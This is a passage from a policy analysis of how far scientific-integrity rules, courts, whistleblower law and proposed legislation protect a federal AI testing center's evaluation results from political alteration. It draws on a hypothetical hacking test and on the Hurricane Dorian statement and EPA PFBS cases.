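Whether misstating uncertainty breaks the rules is less clear than before. Printing a false interval is still falsification. But an official could print the correct interval and add that the test was too uncertain to mean anything. The 2024 order specifically required NIST to represent its scientists' conclusions accurately. Now a complainant would have to argue that the added sentence violates honesty or objectivity, and the official would reply that it was an opinion about the evidence.

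Rewriting the summary has become easier, because the department's order omits the 2024 ban on asking scientists to alter how they present a finding and no longer gives them the option to review documents based on their work. A summary that contradicted the tables would probably still be a violation, but one that called the model's ability "limited" probably would not. If NIST's own managers made the edit for a political reason, a scientist could cite the 2019 clause on non-scientific interference.

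Officials may still move the threshold openly, as a policy decision. Presenting 40% as the staff's original choice would still be dishonest and so presumably a violation. Whether an official may call the new threshold a technical correction is disputed. A complainant could once have argued that this interfered with the design and evaluation of research, but the 2026 order does not protect either from interference.

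The 2024 rules mostly permitted stopping the test, and the current rules still do. But the 2024 order warned leaders not to use research priorities to suppress findings. NIST's 2019 text has a narrower warning, limited to economic motives, and the Commerce Department's current order has no such warning.

The rules on withholding a finished report have changed most. NIST's 2024 order forbade suppression and unreasonable delay, and the department's January 2025 order forbade both when the purpose was political. The 2026 order mentions neither, so a complainant would have to rely on the general principle of transparency. The 2019 order still forbids NIST's managers to suppress a report. If the Deputy Secretary's staff asked to review it and kept it for four months, the 2019 order would not apply to them, and no specific rule in the department's own order would require them to return it.

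## What the law lets anyone enforce

If the Deputy Secretary's staff keep a finished test report for four months, a rule that clearly forbids this helps only if someone can enforce it. Inside the Commerce Department, enforcement depends on a complaint procedure run by people the Secretary supervises. Outside, it depends on a court, Congress, or the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates retaliation against federal whistleblowers. Federal law protects the scientist who complains more than it protects the finding, and none of these channels can easily get the report released or an altered number restored.

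### How easily the rules can change

The 2025 order on Gold Standard Science rests partly on a statute that lets presidents regulate the conduct of executive branch employees. The next president will have the same power and can revoke the order by signing another. A Cabinet secretary has similar freedom to change a department's internal orders. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on how agencies make decisions, generally requires them to ask for public comment on new regulations, but it exempts matters of agency management and personnel. The Commerce Department could therefore adopt, pause and replace its department-wide integrity order, DAO 216-23, without having to consult anyone outside the government.

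Section 9(c) of the 2025 order also states that the order does not create "any right or benefit" that anyone could enforce against the government or its officials. Biden's 2021 memorandum had a similar clause, as most modern executive orders do, and courts generally respect these clauses. If an official published a summary that contradicted the hacking test's tables, neither the tester nor a hospital that relied on the summary could sue under the order. An AI company also couldn't use the order to sue the center for understating its uncertainty.

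The clause doesn't block a lawsuit based on a statute or the Constitution. It also doesn't stop a president from firing an appointee who breaks the order. Firing may be the most effective penalty available, provided the president objects to what the appointee did.

### When courts hold agencies to their own rules

Courts sometimes make an agency follow a rule it never had to adopt. This is called the Accardi doctrine, after a 1954 Supreme Court case. Joseph Accardi, who faced deportation, had asked the Board of Immigration Appeals to let him stay. Justice Department regulations required the board to use its own judgment, but Accardi alleged that the Attorney General had already circulated a list of "unsavory characters" to deport, with his name on it. The Court held that the Attorney General could not dictate the board's decision while the regulations remained in force. Accardi got a hearing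 on his allegation, failed to prove it, and lost when the case returned to the Court a year later.

A tester whose superior wants a different score is in a position similar to the board's. In *Vitarelli v. Seaton* (1959), the Court also ordered the Interior Department to reinstate an employee because the Secretary had ignored the department's procedures for security dismissals, even though the Secretary could have fired him without giving a reason.

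But those cases involved formal regulations and people who stood to lose their homes or jobs. Courts often treat internal instructions differently. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a Social Security employee broke a rule in the agency's claims manual, which cost a woman some of her benefits. The Court held that the manual had no legal force. In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), however, it had faulted the Bureau of Indian Affairs for ignoring its own manual in a dispute over aid to individuals. Lower courts have tried to reconcile such cases by asking whether the agency meant the rule to be binding and whether the rule protects particular people.

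DAO 216-23 is an internal directive, but parts of it might pass that test. If the department disciplined a tester for misconduct without convening the committee the order requires, the tester would have a reasonable argument, though usually before the civil service appeals board rather than in court. If an official rewrote a tester's accurate summary, the tester would have a much weaker case, because the duty of objectivity protects the public in general and the tester has lost no job, pay or benefit.

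The doctrine also applies only while the rule is in force, so a Secretary who found the order inconvenient could amend it before acting.

### Why an evaluation is hard to challenge in court

People who want a court to overturn a federal decision usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets judges set aside arbitrary agency action. Unless another statute provides for review, the action must be final. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines someone's rights or obligations or has legal consequences.

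An evaluation by the center normally has no legal effect. The developer submits its model voluntarily and can release it whatever the score. If an official changed the reported number of solved tasks from 64 to 59 and no warning went out, a hospital might be less prepared for an attack, but its legal position would not change.

In 1993, the Environmental Protection Agency published a report that classified secondhand smoke as a human carcinogen. The tobacco industry sued, and in 1998 a federal trial judge ruled that the agency had committed itself to its conclusion before finishing the research, used evidence selectively, and switched from a 95% to a 90% confidence level. In 2002, an appeals court threw out his decision because the report regulated nobody and so was not something a court could review. It did not settle whether he was right about the science. Later research has firmly supported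 the agency's conclusion, but the appeals court's reasoning would also keep courts from reviewing a report that officials really had rigged to exaggerate or hide a danger.

Courts have been able to intervene when political interference led to a decision with legal force. In a 2013 case Gallo mentions, a federal judge overruled President Obama's health secretary, who had blocked the Food and Drug Administration from allowing girls of any age to buy emergency contraception without a prescription. The judge called her actions politically motivated and scientifically unjustified. The Supreme Court's ruling on the 2020 census also concerned a formal act, the Commerce Secretary's decision to add a question.

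An AI evaluation could also contribute to a formal act, such as an export restriction on a model. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in 2026. Those controls had legal consequences, but Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from APA review. A company might still bring a constitutional claim, but that would be a much harder way to raise a disagreement over the 32% and 29.5% figures.

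A lawsuit over a test the center never ran would probably fail. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can compel an agency to act only where the law requires a specific action. According to Transformer, the center's testing responsibilities aren't written into law.

A finished report that officials are withholding is a little easier to obtain, because anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the agency refuses. But the government can withhold classified material, trade secrets and internal deliberations, and it would probably call an unreleased report a draft. The lawsuit could easily take longer than the four-month delay.

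### What the whistleblower law protects

The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 protects federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is "censorship related to research, analysis, or technical information", which it defines as "any effort to distort, misrepresent, or suppress" such work. An altered count, a false interval, a misleading summary and a suppressed report would all fit this definition. Raising the threshold to 40% would fit only if an official misrepresented the change, for example by attributing the new number to the staff.

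The employee must also reasonably believe that the censorship has broken or will break a law or an official rule, or that it has led or will lead to severe mismanagement, serious waste of public money, misuse of official power, or a "substantial and specific danger" to people's health or safety. A tester could argue that hiding a serious hacking risk endangers hospital patients, but the government might call that danger speculative. It would be easier to show that the censorship broke a rule. The Commerce Department may therefore have also weakened whistleblowers' position when it deleted its ban on political interference, a rule they could have cited.

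Federal employees, former employees and applicants for federal jobs can use the law against an agency that retaliates. They file a complaint with the Office of Special Counsel, which can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board, the civil service appeals board, to suspend a dismissal while the office investigates. If the complaint is unresolved after 120 days, they can take it to the board themselves. The board can order reinstatement, back pay and damages, and the official who retaliated can face discipline.

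The board can't order NIST to restore the 64. The Special Counsel can require an agency head to investigate an employee's disclosure and send the resulting report to the President and Congress, which might embarrass an official into correcting the result. But if the tester accused the Secretary's office, the Secretary would be responsible for the investigation.

The 2012 act doesn't protect public disclosure of classified information, and federal criminal law forbids employees to reveal companies' trade secrets without authorization. The limit on classified information matters less for the center's evaluations, which are mostly unclassified. Testers can also go to Congress. An older statute, quoted in the U.S. Senate's *Scientific Integrity Act* (2026), provides that employees' right to petition Congress "may not be interfered with or denied".

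### What COMPETES and the Information Quality Act add

Section 1009 of the America COMPETES Act of 2007 ordered OSTP to issue principles to "prevent the intentional or unintentional suppression or distortion" of research by civilian agency scientists. Gallo writes that Congress passed the section partly because of perceptions that George W. Bush's administration had politicized federal research. OSTP's director, John Marburger, issued the principles in May 2008. The section also requires civilian agencies that do research to have policies on releasing their results.

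No president can revoke section 1009, so the Commerce Department would probably break the law if it left NIST without any release policy. But the section gives scientists and the public no right to sue over a particular finding. At most, someone harmed by the lack of any policy could ask a court to order the department to write one. The court couldn't require a good policy, and a few vague pages on openness might be enough. In practice, Congress is the main enforcer, through hearings and budgets.

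The Information Quality Act, passed in 2000 as part of a spending bill, requires agencies to let "affected persons" request corrections to published information that fails standards of "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity". The agency that published the information handles both the request and any appeal. Since 2019, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has told agencies to answer requests within 120 days unless the requester agrees to wait longer.

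If NIST reported 59 solved tasks and the logs showed 64, a hospital network or a rival AI company could ask for a correction. If NIST refused, it would probably not have to defend itself in court. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), the salt industry tried to force the National Institutes of Health to release data behind its claims that eating less salt lowers blood pressure. A federal appeals court ruled that the act gives outsiders no legal right to information or to its correctness.

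The act is also better suited to removing an unwelcome finding than to recovering a suppressed one, because nobody can ask for the correction of an unpublished report. A developer can contest a published report that its model is dangerous, and is far more likely than a hospital to have lawyers who study such reports. An appointee who used the 2025 order's complaint process to change the 32% figure would have to follow the same standards of objectivity, but would have little reason to fear a lawsuit.

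### Who has lost job protection

The whistleblower law applies only to certain positions, and the Trump administration has moved some career jobs outside it. An Office of Personnel Management rule (2026) that took effect on March 9 created Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career employees who influence policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), these employees lose the usual right to appeal a dismissal, and the anti-retaliation laws that the Special Counsel enforces no longer cover them.

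Their own agencies are supposed to protect them instead. The Office of Personnel Management's *OPM Finalizes Schedule Policy/Career Rule to Strengthen Accountability* (2026) announced a template policy against retaliation for agencies to adopt, and the Commerce Department has issued its own bulletin on the subject. A policy adviser dismissed after accusing the Deputy Secretary of suppressing a report would therefore have to complain to the department that dismissed them.

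President Trump moved the first positions into the category on June 3, 2026. He moved about 8,000, compared with the 50,000 that the personnel agency had first estimated, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026). The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026) lists four position descriptions at NIST, all for policy advisers or their supervisors. One description can cover several employees. The list doesn't mention the testing center or identify the advisers' offices, so some of the advisers might work at the center.

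The list includes no NIST employees with the title of scientist or engineer, so the center's testers appear to have kept their ordinary protections. It covers more of the Bureau of Industry and Security, including export policy analysts and senior advisers. The Commerce Department might want these people on a committee investigating an AI complaint, where they would now have little job security while judging appointees.

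The President can add positions to the new category, Schedule Policy/Career, by signing another order. The administration has indicated that it is preparing to do so, according to *Undermining independence and eroding transparency* (2026) by the Partnership for Public Service, which studies the civil service. The Partnership also found 137 federal job postings in August that mentioned the category. The American Educational Research Association, whose members rely on research and statistical agencies, warned in *Trump Administration Issues Final Rule on “Schedule Policy/Career” Positions* (2026) that the category could extend to staff at those agencies.

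Employee unions and others have sued. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed three weeks after the June order, argues that the administration is stripping nonpolitical employees of protections that Congress gave them. The rule leaves it to the President to move each position, which may make such cases harder to win. The Congressional Research Service notes that, under current case law, the President is not an "agency" and so isn't subject to review under the APA.

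### A stronger model and the firing that tested it

Federal statistical agencies have better legal protection than NIST does. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to produce accurate and objective statistics, and requires the departments above them to "enable, support, and facilitate" that work. OMB's 2024 Trust Regulation spells out what this means, including that the agencies control the content and release of their own statistics. A department secretary can't replace the regulation with an internal order, and OMB would normally have to propose a change and take public comments before amending it.

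The agencies also announce in advance when they will publish major statistics. The release time of the monthly jobs report is public, so people would notice within minutes if an official held it back. Under OMB's long-standing rules, policy officials don't clear the report, though the White House sees it shortly before release.

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth of 73,000 for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and accused her of rigging the figures, without offering evidence. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, called the firing groundless. The statute sets the commissioner's term at four years "unless sooner removed" and doesn't require the President to have a good reason for removal.

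The bureau kept reporting bad news under an acting commissioner. On September 5, it announced that employers had added only 22,000 jobs in August and, after another revision, that they had cut jobs in June. The firing evidently hadn't made the bureau produce a flattering number. Career staff compile the figures by established methods, and commissioners normally see them only once they are finished. But other effects would be harder to detect, such as a manager putting off an unwelcome change in method or an economist declining to work there.

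Protecting the process thus seems to have worked better than protecting the person in charge. The testing center has neither kind of protection. Its director has no fixed term, and no public schedule shows when its next report is due. The center could similarly commit to publishing each evaluation ten days after finishing it, with security exceptions that an inspector general would check. Outsiders would also need to know when a test had ended.

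Congress could not simply label the center a statistical agency under existing law. The Evidence Act defines a statistical purpose as describing groups without identifying the individuals or organizations in them, but the center has to name the model it tested. The statistical agencies' protections may also change. By February 2026, AERA was commenting on a proposed rule about those agencies' fundamental responsibilities.

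### The Scientific Integrity Act

Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii introduced the Scientific Integrity Act on May 14, 2026, with 20 cosponsors. It would replace the main parts of section 1009 with much more detailed requirements. Agencies would have to prohibit "suppressing, altering, interfering with, delaying without scientific merit" any scientific or technical findings, and bar officials from coercing scientists or retaliating against them for refusing to change a finding.

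The bill covers federal employees and contractors who do, supervise or communicate science, or use it in decisions. It appears to include political appointees, because one clause makes an exception for them on personnel matters. Each agency would need a career employee with research experience as its integrity officer. A complainant could get an administrative hearing and an appeal. If anyone overruled the officer outside that process, the agency head would have to notify Congress and OSTP within 30 days. Currently, the Deputy Secretary could pressure the Commerce Department's officer without Congress hearing of it.

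The bill has weaknesses. OSTP, which answers to the President, would have to approve each agency's policy. The bill would give findings administrative protection, but it doesn't provide for a lawsuit to restore a finding. It also sets no deadline for resolving a complaint.

The ban on delay may be too strict for AI testing. If the center found that a model could break into a widely used hospital system, it might reasonably wait a few weeks to publish so that the system's maker could fix the flaw. The delay would be for security, which is not obviously a "scientific" reason. Congress could add an exception, but it would need a time limit to keep officials from using it whenever a report was inconvenient.

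All 21 senators who introduced the act are Democrats, although Barbati-Dajches wrote that it has bipartisan support. The Senate referred it to a committee on the day they introduced it. Representative Paul Tonko sponsors the House version. Neither version had become law by December 2, when Reed (2026), in *The Economic Case for the Scientific Integrity Act Is More Urgent*, urged the next Congress to take up the act. Any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

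### Bills on the center's own status

Congress has made more progress on a bill to write the testing center into law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032, twice the center's 2026 appropriation. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it.

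Transformer argues that a law creating the center would help insulate it from political influence and make it harder to abolish. Such a law would make a secret closure much less likely, but it wouldn't by itself stop a Secretary from editing the center's reports. To prevent that, Congress would have to give the director the final say over technical findings or require publication by a certain date. Congress could also require tests of certain models, which would give a court a specific duty to enforce.

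The bill calls for a study of moving the center out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or to a separate agency within the department. A broader draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would have moved it out of NIST but kept it in Commerce. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War Departments instead, because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with the center's focus on safety.

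The center could lose some protection if it moved out of NIST. NIST's 2019 ban on suppressing research would no longer cover it, leaving only the Commerce Department's vaguer order or whatever rules its new department had. An agency that buys AI for weapons would also have its own reasons to like or dislike a test result. Congress would do better to decide who may change a finding before deciding where to put the center.

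### Evaluators outside the government

Under other proposals, people outside the civil service would do the testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors and assign them to AI companies. Companies that opted in would pay fees to the clearinghouse, so they couldn't choose a lenient auditor or threaten to take their business elsewhere. The proposal mainly addresses industry influence, but a political official would also find it harder to change 64 to 59 if a private auditor held the logs.

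The government would still oversee the clearinghouse, and an administration could pressure it to drop an auditor who produced unwelcome findings. The Federation itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have limited federal agencies' independence. One of them, *Slaughter*, concerned the President's power to fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

An earlier proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, would have the Commerce Department fund a laboratory and an outside organization run it, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The new laboratory could hire people on better terms than the civil service allows. The Federation cites experts who found that the best sponsors of such laboratories choose the research objectives and let the laboratories decide how to meet them. Under that arrangement,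 an appointee could ask for a hacking test but not pick the 200 tasks. The department could still decline to ask for the test or to renew the contract.

An advocacy group proposed the clearinghouse and the laboratory, and Congress has not created either. The table applies the main options to the hypothetical hacking test.

| Change | Scientific Integrity Act | Putting the center in statute | Evaluation clearinghouse |
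| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alter the count | Forbidden | No added protection by itself | Harder, because the auditor has the logs |
| Drop tasks | Forbidden if it distorts the finding | No added protection by itself | Harder, for the same reason |
| Move the threshold | Permitted as an open policy decision | Preventable if Congress sets the threshold or a procedure for changing it | Harder if auditors must use a standard fixed in advance |
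| Misstate the uncertainty | Forbidden if it misrepresents the finding | No added protection by itself | The auditor could contradict it, if free to speak |
| Rewrite the summary | Forbidden if it alters the finding; "limited" still arguable | Preventable if the director has the final say | The auditor could publish its own, if allowed |
| Withhold or delay the report | Forbidden without scientific merit | Preventable if the law sets a deadline | Depends on who controls publication |
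| Stop the test | Not clearly covered | Preventable if the law requires the test | Less likely for companies that opt in |

### The objection to insulation

Each of these proposals would take some power away from officials whom voters can remove, at least indirectly. In its June order, the White House argues that the President needs subordinates who carry out the priorities he was elected on, and that civil service rules protect bad employees. It cites survey results in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believed they could remove an employee for serious misconduct, and only a quarter for seriously poor performance. Americans for Prosperity's *OPM’s Final “Schedule Policy/Career” Rule is Published* makes the constitutional argument that the people who execute policy must ultimately answer to the elected President.

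Career testers can abuse their independence too. A team frightened of AI might choose unusually easy tasks, or assume that any model that is good at puzzles could shut down a hospital. If nobody above them could question the result, the public would be stuck with their judgment. An integrity officer who had spent a career among such scientists might be slow to see the problem. Outside auditors may have biases too, and they are even less accountable to voters.

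These concerns justify letting officials fire incompetent testers, order a second evaluation, and publish their disagreement with the first. But the case for political control is much stronger when an adviser is recommending a threshold than when someone is counting solved tasks.

Supporters of the Scientific Integrity Act have not always kept to that distinction. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Advancing the Scientific Integrity Act* (2026) describes the bill as clarifying that science "should determine policy". The bill states only that science should "help inform and guide" policy decisions, which leaves elected officials free to accept a 3% risk that the scientists wouldn't.

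Insulation may also reduce the center's influence. ABC News reported that some people favor closer ties between the center and the White House because they could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Officials might not read an isolated center's reports, even excellent ones. But officials can pay close attention to a report without being able to edit it, and the Senate bill's 30-day notice to Congress would make it riskier for them to try to edit one.

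## Investigations of altered risk findings at agencies with integrity policies

Political officials have changed risk findings at agencies that already had integrity policies, and in a few cases investigators later determined who did what. The best-documented cases involve weather forecasting and chemical safety. One took place in the Commerce Department, whose Secretary has much the same authority over NOAA, the weather and oceans agency, as over NIST.

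### The unsigned hurricane statement

On September 1, 2019, as Hurricane Dorian approached the southeastern coast, President Trump tweeted that Alabama was among the states that would most likely be hit harder than anticipated. About twenty minutes later, the National Weather Service's Birmingham office tweeted that Alabama would "NOT see any impacts." In *Request for Information Pursuant to the Inspector General Act of 1978*, the Commerce Department's Inspector General, Gustafson (2019), initially treated the office's tweet as an apparent reply to the President. Her investigators later concluded that the forecasters had been answering questions from the public, and found no evidence that they knew about the President's tweet.

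The acting White House chief of staff, Mick Mulvaney, emailed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross on September 5 to ask for a correction, an explanation or both. The next day NOAA, which runs the Weather Service, said in an unsigned statement that forecasts since August 28 had shown that tropical-storm-force winds could reach Alabama, and that the Birmingham tweet "spoke in absolute terms" inconsistent with the probabilities. Ross and Mulvaney had both approved the text, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NOAA's September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (2020).

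The statement criticized how forecasters had expressed their uncertainty but changed no forecast. That narrow criticism had some basis, because the advisories had shown some chance of tropical-storm-force winds in part of Alabama. But Alabama residents wanted to know whether to prepare for a hurricane, and they didn't need to. Though the Inspector General did not judge the statement's scientific accuracy, she found that the Birmingham staff had acted properly in sending a public safety message.

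Something similar could happen with the invented hacking test. If the center warned about a model that scored 32%, the Secretary's office could announce that the warning was too absolute because the 95% interval includes 30%. Every number in the report would stay the same, but fewer people would act on it.

### Who could be held responsible

NOAA's Scientific Integrity Officer received four complaints between September 9 and 11, 2019. The accused included the agency's acting head, so the officer brought in an outside organization, the National Academy of Public Administration, to investigate. Its panel reported in March 2020. Stephen Volz, who ran NOAA's satellite service, made the final decision on June 15, 280 days after the first complaint.

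In *Final Decision on Allegations of Scientific Misconduct*, Volz (2020) agreed with the panel that Neil Jacobs, NOAA's acting administrator, and Julie Roberts, its communications director, had broken the agency's integrity policy. Under political pressure, they had issued a statement that criticized the Birmingham forecasters' work, and they had not given the forecasters a chance to review it. The panel concluded that they acted intentionally, knowingly or in reckless disregard of the policy. It rejected an allegation that NOAA had improperly restricted what its scientists could tell the press, because the agency routinely sent media questions through its communications office during major storms.

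Neither Jacobs nor Roberts had wanted a statement. They twice recommended removing the reference to the Birmingham office, a change that Volz thought might have avoided the violation. The reference stayed in, and they still released the text as a NOAA document.

Because the policy applied only to NOAA personnel, the panel couldn't judge Ross, his chief of staff or anyone at the White House, and it was unable to interview several people who had been heavily involved. It could hold only two officials responsible, both of whom had tried to soften the statement.

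NIST's 2019 order has the same gap. If the Deputy Secretary's staff dictated a misleading summary and NIST's director released it, only the director would have broken NIST's rule.

The Inspector General could investigate department officials above NOAA. She didn't assess compliance with NOAA's integrity policy, but she concluded that the department had led a flawed process that discounted NOAA's participation and had required a statement that did not serve NOAA's interests. One NOAA employee had deleted relevant text messages. Ross's chief of staff, Michael Walsh, called her report "unsupported". He accused her of quoting selectively and ignoring the department's basic governance structures, according to Courthouse News. Walsh's objection about governance had some merit, because the Secretary does have authority over NOAA. But Ross could have criticized the forecasters in his own name. Issuing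 the criticism through NOAA made it look as if a scientific agency was correcting its own staff.

The Inspector General sent the report to Ross on June 26, 2020, and planned to post a version on June 29. By July 1 she had accused the department of blocking the release, which the department denied, according to Government Executive's *IG: Hurricane Dorian 'Sharpiegate' Report Was 'Delayed, Thwarted and Effectively Estopped'* (2020).

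### What happened afterward

None of Volz's ten recommendations was to punish anyone or withdraw the statement. Roberts had already moved to another Commerce agency in December 2019. Soon after the storm, NOAA's leaders visited Weather Service offices in and around Alabama to express confidence in the forecasters, and Volz wrote that the communities there received this well.

He also urged the Commerce Department to adopt an integrity policy covering its own political leaders and to train them in it. The department issued a department-wide order in January 2025, four years and seven months later, but its next leaders soon paused it. NOAA revised its own policy in the meantime. The revised policy, NOAA (2024), counted deliberately discrediting scientific analysis in public communications as suppression of science, a description that fits the Dorian statement well. NOAA returned to its older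 order in June 2025.

Jacobs leads NOAA again. President Trump nominated him in 2025, and the Senate confirmed him that October. In July, while the nomination was pending, NOAA put Volz on administrative leave over what the agency called an unrelated matter.

Jacobs is an atmospheric scientist with relevant experience, and he resisted the statement, so his return doesn't show that the administration was rewarding a violation. But any appointee who looks up the case will see that breaking the policy did not end Jacobs's career at the agency.

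### How PFBS got two safe doses

The closest match to an edited AI threshold is an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) case involving PFBS, one of the "forever chemicals", which break down very slowly. Manufacturers use PFBS in paints, cleaning agents and stain-repellent coatings, and it has been found in drinking water. In March 2018, EPA scientists began work on its reference dose, the daily amount people can take in over a lifetime without an appreciable risk of harm. Officials use reference doses to help decide how thoroughly to clean up contaminated sites.

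The scientists started from an experiment in which pregnant mice received PFBS and their newborn pups had less thyroid hormone. In the EPA's final version, issued in April 2021, they converted the result to a human dose of 0.095 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, then divided it by three uncertainty factors: 3 for differences between mice and people, 10 for differences among people, and 10 for gaps in the research.

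0.095 / (3 × 10 × 10) = 0.095 / 300 ≈ 0.0003

Political appointees kept this value but added a second one that used a factor of 3 instead of 10 for the gaps in the research. The agency treats each factor of 3 as roughly the square root of 10, so two of them multiply to 10. The second value's divisor was therefore 100 instead of 300.

0.095 / 100 ≈ 0.001

The version published in January 2021 therefore gave a range of 0.0003 to 0.001, according to the law firm Goldberg Segalla's *EPA Releases Updated Toxicity Assessment for PFBS*. For an adult weighing 70 kilograms, that is 21 to 70 micrograms a day. The top of the range matched the April version's value for exposures lasting up to about a tenth of a lifetime.

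Nobody had altered the mouse data. The appointees changed only the allowance for what scientists didn't know, and the safe dose more than tripled.

A range can be an honest way to report uncertainty, but a reference dose already accounts for it through the factors in the divisor. This range gave users two values, and a January 2021 clearance draft, EPA's *Human Health Toxicity Values for Perfluorobutane Sulfonic Acid* (2021), advised risk assessors to decide which one suited their purpose. A company responsible for a cleanup could have chosen the higher dose and saved money. One EPA scientist called the range illogical because it implied that every value in it was protective. Some of the agency's regional offices had to ask which value to use.

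The equivalent in the hacking test would be to replace the 30% threshold with "30% to 40%". A model that scored 32% would then warrant a warning if the low end of the range were applied but not if the high end were, and an official who didn't want to issue a warning could say that the published standard allowed withholding it.

### Eleven weeks of changes

The PFBS toxicity assessment had been through two rounds of review inside the EPA, by other agencies and by outside experts before scientists submitted it for final clearance on October 6, 2020. They expected to publish it on October 30, but on October 26 a political appointee in the EPA's chemical safety office told that office's scientists to review it again, focusing on the uncertainty factors. The office had already reviewed the draft twice without objecting to those factors, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA's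 January 2021 PFBS Toxicity Assessment Did Not Uphold the Agency's Commitments* (2023).

This time the reviewers objected, in a November 9 memo. The research office and the chemical safety office met but couldn't agree. On December 17, EPA Administrator Andrew Wheeler met with appointees from several offices and accepted a proposal to publish both sets of values. By one account of the meeting, he called the choice of factor a policy decision that needed no further peer review.

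The scientists who wrote the assessment didn't learn of this until January 6, 2021. A senior research official warned the next day that the new values would need another review. The appointees wanted to publish before the administration left office, so nobody sent the new values to scientific reviewers. The EPA released the assessment on January 19, the administration's last full day.

The authors refused to have their names on the assessment. One of the scientists who had conducted the late review also declined, to avoid media criticism, so the agency was listed as the author. The notice that Wheeler signed, EPA's *Human Health Toxicity Values for Perfluorobutane Sulfonic Acid and Related Compound* (2021), described the review process as "rigorous and thorough" and didn't mention the late change. But the agency posted a memo from the chemical safety office beside the assessment, which gave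 careful readers a clue that its scientists had disagreed.

### The scientific case for the smaller factor

In EPA's *OCSPP senior toxicologist review of the draft document* (2020), toxicologists from the chemical safety office argued that a lack of thyroid hormone comes before any damage to the developing brain. They reasoned that a dose low enough to protect the thyroid should also protect the brain, so they saw no need for an extra allowance to cover the lack of studies on PFBS and brain development. They also cited a 28-day study in which rats showed no mammary gland damage even at 1,000 milligrams per kilogram a day. They agreed that the lack of long-term studies was a real gap and would have used a factor of 3 to account for it.

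The PFBS assessment gave more weight to gaps in the evidence. Related chemicals had raised concerns about the immune system and mammary gland development, but no study had specifically examined those effects for PFBS. The reviewers conceded that the available measurements might not be comprehensive.

Competent toxicologists could defend either factor, and the Inspector General found no evidence that anyone had coerced the reviewers. The case is especially relevant to AI because an appointee who wants a milder finding may not have to invent an argument for it. Some of the agency's own scientists may sincerely support that finding, and the appointee only has to ask them at the right moment and skip the peer review that might have settled the matter.

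Wheeler's reported description of the factor as a policy decision also had some basis. The choice fits what the Red Book called "risk assessment policy", since the evidence alone doesn't determine whether the factor should be 3 or 10. But the EPA had normally made that choice through its scientific process and published a single value. If Wheeler wanted to accept more risk from PFBS, he could have left the reference dose alone and explained why cleanup rules should be less strict.

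### Withdrawal and the long argument over blame

The EPA's 2012 integrity policy, then in force, barred all employees, including political appointees, from altering scientific findings or delaying their release. It was broader than NOAA's policy in that it covered everyone at the agency who had made the decision.

Even so, nobody used it to stop the change. A senior research official called the November memo "blatant political interference" in an email to colleagues, but the research office's managers didn't take the matter to the integrity official. On January 11, one of the office's scientists went to that official, alleging an "assault on scientific integrity", but asked only for advice and didn't want to make a formal allegation. Two days later, an official from the chemical safety office raised concerns with the EPA's science advisor. The agency hadn't finished a procedure for handling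 such complaints, and it published the assessment without resolving either. The Inspector General didn't hear about them until February 2.

The EPA's new leaders withdrew the assessment on February 9, three weeks after it was published, and said political interference had compromised it. The agency reissued it in April with the single lifetime value of 0.0003. The Inspector General found no evidence that anyone had relied on the January version. The correction was fast, but it followed a change of president. If the same administration had stayed in office, the officials who had approved the range would have decided whether to withdraw it.

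The Inspector General conducted the evaluation from June 2021 to September 2022 and published the report in March 2023. Investigators asked eight former officials and staff for interviews, but only two agreed. The report recommended clearer rules on late scientific objections and on when a reference dose may be a range. It also recommended new quality checks after major changes, prompt notice to authors, and immediate referral of interference concerns to the Inspector General.

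The EPA rejected all five recommendations, although its leaders by then agreed that the interference had been wrong. They argued that the existing policy already prohibited what the appointees had done and that a determined appointee would ignore a new procedure too. In their view, rules for telling authors that a conclusion had been changed might suggest that such changes were acceptable. They wanted more accountability for violators instead.

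Inspector General O'Donnell replied in *Office of Inspector General Report No. 23-E-0013* (2023) that his office had tied each recommendation to what happened with PFBS. In June 2024, 15 months after the report, he was still discussing corrective actions with the agency in *Response to Planned Corrective Actions for Office of Inspector General Report* (2024).

I think the Inspector General had the better argument. The EPA was right that better paperwork won't stop someone willing to break the rules, but the managers involved didn't agree on whether anyone had broken them. Career managers in the research office saw political interference, while those in the chemical safety office saw a difference of scientific opinion. A deadline for objections would have made that dispute much less important. Similarly, if an AI testing center barred every office from reopening a threshold after the score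 is known, except in writing and with a new review, a late change would be easy to recognize.

In *Trump Appointees Interfered To Weaken EPA Assessment Of Toxic Chemical* (Perkins, 2023), anonymous EPA scientists said that several employees had willingly helped the appointees and that the agency never reprimanded or fired them. The appointees had left with the administration, so the agency could no longer discipline them. The 2025 order on Gold Standard Science later returned the EPA to its 2012 policy as it stood on the day the range came out.

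### Dicamba and a court that could act

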